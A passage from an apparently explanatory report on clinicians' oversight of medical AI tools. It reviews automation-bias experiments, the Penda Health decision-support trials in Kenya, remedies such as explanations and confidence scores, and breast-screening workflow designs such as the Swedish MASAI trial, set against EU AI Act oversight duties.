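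Oskrochi replies that the absence of a safety case is still a sign of poor practice. That is fair, but the study didn't measure whether having one prevents harm. Past failures described in Oskrochi's paper give a better idea of where the process could help. In one, an electronic record system sent clinical orders to the wrong locations, so nobody carried them out, and at least 149 cases of patient harm followed. A team that walked through a single referral and asked who would receive it would have had a good chance of finding the problem. In another, a coding error in software for estimating heart risk went undetected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. A local workshop would probably have missed that error because it was inside the supplier's product.

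The process is therefore most useful for local hazards, and only if people carry it out before they write it up. The follow-up analysis recommends combining central assessment with local risk management. Hospitals could then share a standard list of scribe hazards and spend their 20 hours testing the controls in their own clinics.

A reader can usually tell a working safety case from a copied one by looking for claims that could turn out to be false. For example, "Clinicians review all notes" commits the hospital to very little, but "Clinicians find at least 60% of serious errors, and the clinical owner suspends the scribe if a test shows less than 50%" requires someone to measure what share of serious errors clinicians find.

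## How well clinicians catch AI errors

A hospital that puts such a figure in its safety case needs some idea of what is realistic. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave clinicians wrong AI advice and recorded how they responded. Clinicians often follow the wrong advice. They also often reject correct advice, which gets less attention and can harm more patients.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

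Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a false flag or to miss something because the software raised no flag. Clinicians can also make the opposite error, keeping a wrong answer after the AI has offered the right one. An average accuracy score doesn't separate these errors, so a tool can raise the average while leading some doctors to abandon correct diagnoses.

To tell whether an AI's answer changed a clinician's mind, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers with cited sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer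 in 64.3% of cases. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases.

The physicians replaced 17 correct answers with the AI's wrong ones, which is 35% of the 48 cases where this could have happened but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A supplier could honestly quote either figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of reversal among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task with AI two weeks later. The rate was about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for a clinician who has 36 seconds per output.

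Another method compares clinicians who see the AI's suggestion with others who don't. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 consultations with simulated patients, and ran the AI in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who didn't see it did so in 38.8%. The difference could be due to chance, and one of the authors' affiliations is the tool's maker. Still, the 38.8% shows that a doctor who agrees with a wrong output hasn't necessarily followed it, since some cases mislead both doctors and software.

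Whether the AI helps depends on both rates and on how often the AI and the doctors are wrong. Suppose doctors working alone would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and they respond to advice as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. If the AI is wrong in 50 cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', they lose about 16 correct answers by following its wrong advice and gain 61 by accepting its corrections. They also keep 34 of their own errors despite correct advice, about twice as many as the errors the AI caused. If an update makes the AI wrong in 300 cases, they lose 96 correct answers and gain only 45, although they check its advice just as well as before. In this example, the AI does more harm than good once it is wrong more than about 17% of the time.

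### From mammograms to language models

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the effect on highly experienced readers was a surprise.

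Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The experiment showed that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it can't show how often this will happen in a screening clinic.

Experience may protect against AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Of the scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% normal without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% normal both times. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the contrast with the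 mammogram experiment may be due to chance. A hospital whose most junior doctors read scans at night should probably plan for the worse result.

All these examples involve something the software wrongly showed. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of what happens when the software misses a cancer. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it exposes a weakness in any protocol that tells clinicians to check the AI's flags, because those checks don't cover cancers the AI fails to flag.

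Language models add to the problem by presenting their errors in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases where they were planted, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

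The best evidence that clinicians neglect good AI advice comes from an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Fifty American physicians worked on difficult written cases with their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians had access to much better answers than their own but made little use of them. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting and attachment to first impressions might explain this, but didn't test either explanation.

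In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Asking a colleague for a second opinion therefore carries some of the same risk, particularly if the colleague has already seen the AI's answer.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

These experiments used test cases. The fullest evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to a language model and returns comments.

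*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes two versions of Penda's decision support tool. In the first, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. The second, from January 2025, reviews the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians may ignore the yellow bell. They must acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but the decision remains theirs. Penda had to adjust the thresholds by trial and error. Early versions showed red so often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed that rule, but missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

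Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the first version was in use, according to Korom and colleagues' dates. The model's guidance on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations reached the final record. In 118 encounters, a risk present in the clinician's first notes was entirely gone from the final record. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. Some of the 67 recommendations may have matched what the clinician would have written anyway, as in the Spanish simulation, but clinician review was a weak check because it let through more than half of the harmful advice.

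Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the early months of the same version and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. The reviewers must have applied different standards, unless the tool or the cases had changed substantially in between. A hospital should expect the team behind a project to rate its safety more favorably than other reviewers would.

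The second version of the tool looked better. In 2025, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. However, several authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, and the physicians' ratings may partly reflect how well the notes were written.

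A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure. The AI group's notes were better, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool.

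An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, which gives an unusually direct view of the clinician's check:

| What the panel examined | Result in 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | 918 safe and appropriate, fully or mostly; 40 neutral; 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| What the clinician did | 195 followed it fully; 573 partly; 232 not at all |
| Whether that decision was justified | 284 justified; 716 not justified |

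Clinicians' main failing here was neglecting sound advice. Only 82 of the alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered sound. The panel worked from records, whereas the clinician may have known that a patient had refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Such knowledge might justify some of the 634 decisions, but probably not most of them.

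The usual protocol guards against clinicians following wrong AI advice, but not against their ignoring correct advice. It requires them to give a reason for rejecting the advice but rarely requires anyone to check whether the reason was sound. A clinic in Penda's position would learn more by reviewing 20 ignored red alerts a month than by reminding staff not to trust the software too much. These reviews will become more useful as models improve, because more of the ignored advice will be correct. The trial used GPT-4o, and newer models have since surpassed it.

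### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Patients in the AI group did slightly worse in the raw figures, with 102 failures in 4,693 against 94 in 4,654, but the adjusted odds ratio was below 1, which favours the AI group. The difference probably arose because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI-group patients also had higher failure rates for other reasons, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

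Two invented clinics show how this works:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with the AI in both clinics, yet the AI group does worse overall because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results. In the Penda trial, the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. That fits this explanation, but the 14 estimates aren't separate confirmations because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

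The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but it doesn't prove that the tool works. The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. According to the medical reference service epocrates, that would take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital that compares raw complication rates on wards with and without an AI tool will have the same problem, and far fewer patients, so it should at least compare similar wards.

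### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis without an explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought no clear gain.

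However, when the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the step-by-step reasoning or only the answer. With the ranked list, which looks like good clinical practice, they accepted it 80% of the time. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have helped them reject wrong answers. Part of the gain may have come from the model itself, which was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. On cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, the reasoning still had an advantage, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

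Citations have a similar drawback. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Physicians also accepted right answers from the AI more often when citations supported them, so supporting citations seem to make doctors more likely to agree in general. For image-based tools, *AI Consilium (2026)*, a paper on testing medical language models, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

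The most promising trial tested confidence scores. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were seriously wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical confidence rating. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families rather than using ChatGPT's own stated confidence. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Because the general accuracy figure and the traffic light were tested together, it is unclear which of them helped.

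A traffic light also makes mistakes. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Clinicians then see 17 red lights, nine of them false, and two wrong outputs marked green. Those two may be harder to catch than they would be without the light, because a second system has rated them correct. A hospital that buys such a feature should test separately how often staff accept wrong outputs marked green.

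Recording a doctor's opinion before she sees the AI's answer lets a hospital count both failures. Without that record, the hospital can see that she agreed with the AI but can't tell whether she changed her mind. The evidence that deciding first also prevents errors is weaker. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, and they still gave up 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. No group saw the AI first, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped. Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors improved with either order.

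All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A hospital that offers its nurses 45 minutes of training shouldn't list it in the hazard log as the main control against wrong advice.

Reminders have hardly been tested alone. The benchmark figure in Qazi and colleagues' trial was a kind of reminder, but it came with the traffic light. Penda's red pop-up is more forceful because clinicians must acknowledge it before continuing, yet they still ignored the advice entirely in 23.2% of the reviewed cases. Active encouragement by managers seems to have had more effect there than the pop-up alone. Somebody still has to check what clinicians do after they acknowledge a pop-up.

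### Loss of skill

Clinicians who check AI well today may check it less well after years of working with it. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The study compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

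If the fall in detection is real, an AI outage would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system. In 200 colonoscopies without AI, the doctors would find adenomas in about 45 patients instead of 57. But the study wasn't randomised, and patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the earlier and later periods. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Sánchez, whose searches ran to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, so the evidence comes from one speciality in one country.

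At Penda, by contrast, Korom and colleagues report that the share of AI-group visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during their study. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the problems before the tool pointed them out. They may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that avoid a red response. Telling which would require testing them without the tool.

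Hospitals can collect this evidence themselves by doing some procedures without AI and tracking the results, much as Sánchez proposes. They need to pool results across doctors, because to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department needs about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, far more than one doctor performs in a few months. For image reading, hospitals can more easily test staff on archived scans with the AI switched off, and can do so in the same session as the planted-error test.

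### Ben Green's objection and the reply

If clinicians miss this many errors, a law that relies on their oversight could do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. The requirement therefore gives false reassurance, and agencies adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have had to justify or reject. He also argued that the requirement shifts blame for failures from the people who chose the tool to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch its errors.

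Green wrote about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices. Most diagnostic software, by contrast, needs outside certification, so the clinician's check isn't the only protection patients have against a bad product. His argument applies most strongly to products such as AI scribes, some of which avoid device regulation partly because a human is supposed to review their output. It also applies to a hospital that requires a two-minute check of each of 300 daily outputs, which takes ten hours, but staffs only three. In both cases, someone has used the check to justify the product without first finding out whether the check works.

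Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to produce such evidence about its own staff. A hospital can impose the rule on itself, for example by not putting a system into use until clinicians reject at least 70% of planted errors in a test.

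Defenders of oversight accept much of the evidence but say that oversight can be designed to work better. The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should build distrust of human overseers into their rules. On this view, a hospital should design and test human oversight like any other safety control, and spread it over the real-time, systemic and compliance levels. The trials give this approach some support, because how well clinicians caught errors depended partly on choices that designers and hospitals make. Radiologists' acceptance of wrong diagnoses varied from about 30% to 80% with the format of the advice, and a traffic light raised physicians' scores.

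Several layers of oversight also limit how long an error can continue. If a faulty update produces ten wrong outputs a week and clinicians catch 65% of them, 3.5 a week get through, or 182 in a year. If a monthly review finds the pattern and the hospital suspends the system, only about 15 get through. But no one has yet shown in a trial that hospitals with layered oversight harm fewer patients. An extra layer also adds little if it depends on the first. For example, a monthly comparison of the software's results with signed reports counts every wrong output that a clinician accepted as an agreement, so it can't find the errors that the first check missed.

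The reviewers need evidence of the correct answer that doesn't depend on the original reading. Later scans, laboratory results and final diagnoses can provide it for some patients. For the rest, a department could take 50 cases a month in which the radiologist agreed with the software and ask a second radiologist to read them without seeing either result. If the first radiologist and the software were both wrong in 2% of such cases, the sample would contain about 12 errors a year. That is too few to calculate a precise error rate, but enough to show what kinds of error the department's radiologists accept.

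## Deciding where in the workflow a clinician checks the AI

Rereading 50 cases a month finds errors only after the reports have gone out. A hospital can catch some of them earlier by changing when the clinician sees the AI's answer, or which cases get a second look. The AI Act leaves this choice to the hospital, within the provider's instructions.

### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through | Cost in time |
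|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, AI second | Findings the clinician overlooked | Errors that both make; good advice that the clinician rejects | The whole task plus a comparison |
| AI first, clinician second | Obvious mistakes in the AI's answer | Plausible mistakes; findings the AI left out | Often the least per case |
| Both at once | Findings that either one notices | Abnormalities outside the AI's marks; convincing false marks | Close to working unaided, sometimes less |
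| AI as one of two readers | Errors on which the AI and the clinician disagree, if the arbiter picks the right side | Errors that both make; correct AI findings that the arbiter dismisses | Half the initial readings, but usually more arbitration |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Errors in high-risk cases, which two clinicians read | Abnormal cases with low scores that the only reader misses | Large savings if most cases are low-risk |
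| Clinician reviews uncertain cases only | Errors where the AI signals doubt | Confident errors, which nobody sees | The largest savings |

For lung nodules on CT scans, radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's marks had a sensitivity about 2 percentage points higher than those who saw the marks from the start, according to *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review. Only two studies made this comparison. Reading first also lengthened the work, while seeing the marks from the start shortened it. In contrast, a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. The 52 studies covered many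 kinds of task, so neither order is likely to be best for every task.

Claims about time vary even more. In a mammography experiment that *ESR Essentials* describes, AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and left reading time almost unchanged at about two and a half minutes. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists assessed an average of 118 cases an hour with AI and 79 without, but the spread around those averages was nearly as large as the averages.

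### First opinion or second opinion

The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the two orders for diagnosis. It gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

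Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). It also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference too could be due to chance.

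Both groups beat the unaided score of 75%. That score comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI, so their improvement includes anything they would have gained by looking at the case again. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on the analysis, so neither order produced a team that was clearly better than the model. The gap between AI alone and clinicians with AI was wider in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, where clinicians scored 57.5% with AI and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

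The trial also found that a doctor's answers can influence an AI's second opinion. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the instruction evidently didn't work. A hospital can prevent this influence by having the software save the doctor's answer, run the model without it, and then show the two together.

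*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett et al., version published in 2026) describes its findings as hypothesis-generating. The written cases already contained the history and test results, but with a real patient, seeing the AI's answer early might also narrow the questions a doctor asks.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

Breast screening has the best-tested protocol. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which is a lot of work when nearly all the women are healthy. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden used AI to decide which scans needed the second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), set out the procedure:

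1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists look at the images without the marks, then with them, but they can see the score throughout.
4. Scores above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, carry an extra flag. Radiologists should recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false positive.
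5. Radiologists make every recall decision and can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two.
6. If the software produces no score, the scan goes through ordinary double reading.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, a rule that excluded one of the 16. The interim results show where the cancers were:

| Score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
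|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | – |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final analysis, which covered about 106,000 women. Screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, at 155 per 100,000 women against 176, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer cancers per 100,000 to 32 more. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure.

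Higher sensitivity alone doesn't prove that women benefit, because finding more harmless cancers also raises it. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, some of which would never spread, compared with 38 in the other group. In the final results, however, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which is reassuring.

The 44% cut in workload comes from the interim results, in which there were 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, including consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues didn't measure time, but they estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, AI reduced the work by the equivalent of 4.6 months for one radiologist. The effect on a breast centre's overall workload may be smaller than the percentage suggests. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) found that halving screen reading would have only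 a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since each reading takes under a minute and they have many other duties.

The Swedish design also made deliberate use of automation bias. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. This works only while the scores are accurate, and the researchers warn that over-reliance could grow with time. But the radiologists overrode most of the extra flags. Of the 490 scans with that flag, they recalled 189 women, 136 of whom had cancer, and cleared the other 301 under the exception for obvious false positives.

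### What the Swedish protocol leaves to the hospital

The trial took place before the AI Act, but its protocol covers much of what the Act asks of human oversight.

| Duty | What the protocol provides | What the hospital still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a): spotting unexpected performance | The trial team compared recall rates with the earlier average of 2.1% | Who watches the figures, and what change requires action |
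| Article 14(4)(b): automation bias | Radiologists look before the marks appear, but they already know the score | Whether to hide the score as well, and how to test for over-reliance |
| Article 14(4)(c): correct interpretation | Each score has a set number of readers, and recall is the default above 9.8 | What makes a false positive "obvious" |
| Article 14(4)(d): override | Radiologists make every recall decision | Where they record why they cleared a woman with the extra flag |
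| Article 14(4)(e): safe halt | Scans without a score go to two radiologists | Who declares an outage, and who does the extra reading |
| Article 26: competence | More than two years' experience for reading alone | Whether two years is right for its own staff |

Reading the low-score scans is the hardest job to staff well. With one cancer in about 5,000 scans, a radiologist reading 50 an hour would find one every 100 hours, and few people stay alert that long with so little to find. Kotter and colleagues call for research into mental load so that hospitals can set sensible limits on oversight work. Until that research exists, a hospital could keep these sessions short and restrict them to experienced readers. Lång and colleagues themselves expect the two-year rule to need revision.

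The hospital could trace each cancer that appears between screening rounds back to the earlier scan and its score. At the Swedish rate, a service that screens 20,000 women would have about 31 such cancers to review. This review would reveal more than rereading a small random sample of low-score scans, where cancer is so rare that the hospital would learn little.

The protocol needs a separate plan for outages. In the trial, the software failed to score 0.8% of scans, few enough for a department to read twice easily. If the whole system goes down, a service that screens 200 women a day needs about 416 readings a day instead of 232. Over five days that adds 920 readings, or about 18 hours of work. A service that has already cut its rota may have nobody to do it. Screening results can usually wait a little, so the protocol could hold scans for two working days and then switch to double reading,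 with the extra sessions agreed in advance. It should forbid one radiologist from clearing scans alone when there is no score.

The thresholds are specific to one version of one product. The designers calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7% of the Swedish scans scored 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the Swedish trial. After an upgrade, the same cut-off sorts women differently, so the hospital has to check it again.

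### Other places for the AI in breast screening

Germany kept both radiologists in its nationwide PRAIM study, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as normal and usually gave no prompt on the others. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists spent about 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 on untagged ones and 99 when the safety net was triggered.

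The German arrangement saves time by making readings quicker, while the Swedish one removes some readings. The German arrangement also gives each woman two human readers, though both may look less carefully at a scan tagged normal. The German study found more cancers with AI than without, but it wasn't randomised and radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so the Swedish figures are stronger evidence.

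A third option is to let the AI replace the second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) compared this with standard double reading at two NHS centres. Human readings fell by 50%, but arbitrations, in which further readers decide whether to recall a woman, rose by 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. The study estimates that using the AI saves 40% of reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. However, its baseline omits the arbitrations already done under double reading. Including them reduces the saving to about 34%, close to the 32% that *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates for Google's system.

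The threshold for an AI recall largely determines how many cases go to arbitration. In one study covered by the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), arbitrations rose by 305% at one setting and by 113% at a stricter one. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, also covered by the review, adding AI as a third reader purely as an extra safeguard saved no readings and sent 38% more scans to discussion. A hospital short of senior radiologists should look at the arbitration figure first, because senior radiologists are the most likely to do the arbitration.

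### Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

Radiologists in the Swedish trial did well with the AI's output in view, but in a large experiment on chest X-rays, seeing it didn't improve radiologists' average accuracy. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, in which 227 radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. When radiologists saw its estimates, their assessments moved closer to the AI's and they took 4% longer. Giving them the patient's clinical history did improve their average accuracy.

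The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's estimates helped when they put the chance of disease very low and did harm when they fell in the uncertain middle range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated its estimate as separate evidence although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of disease at 30% because of a faint shadow, and the AI might put it at 40% because of the same shadow. She would be counting the shadow twice if she then raised her estimate to 50%.

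If radiologists can't unlearn these habits, it may be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases for one finding, cloudy areas in the lung, with radiologist time at $10 a patient. When a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

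The calculation covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist looks for all of them. It also assumes that nobody checks the X-rays the AI is confident about. If the AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays and wrong about 1% of those, seven errors reach patients however good the radiologists are. The department saves about 33 hours of reading in exchange.

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have turned this idea into a broader proposal. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three models. In the first, the AI prepares the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI writes the report. In the third, the hospital allocates some cases to the AI, some to radiologists and some to both. A trauma centre might let AI go first overnight and have doctors go first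 when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilots to test these models in clinics, so for now the models are better seen as designs than as proven practice.

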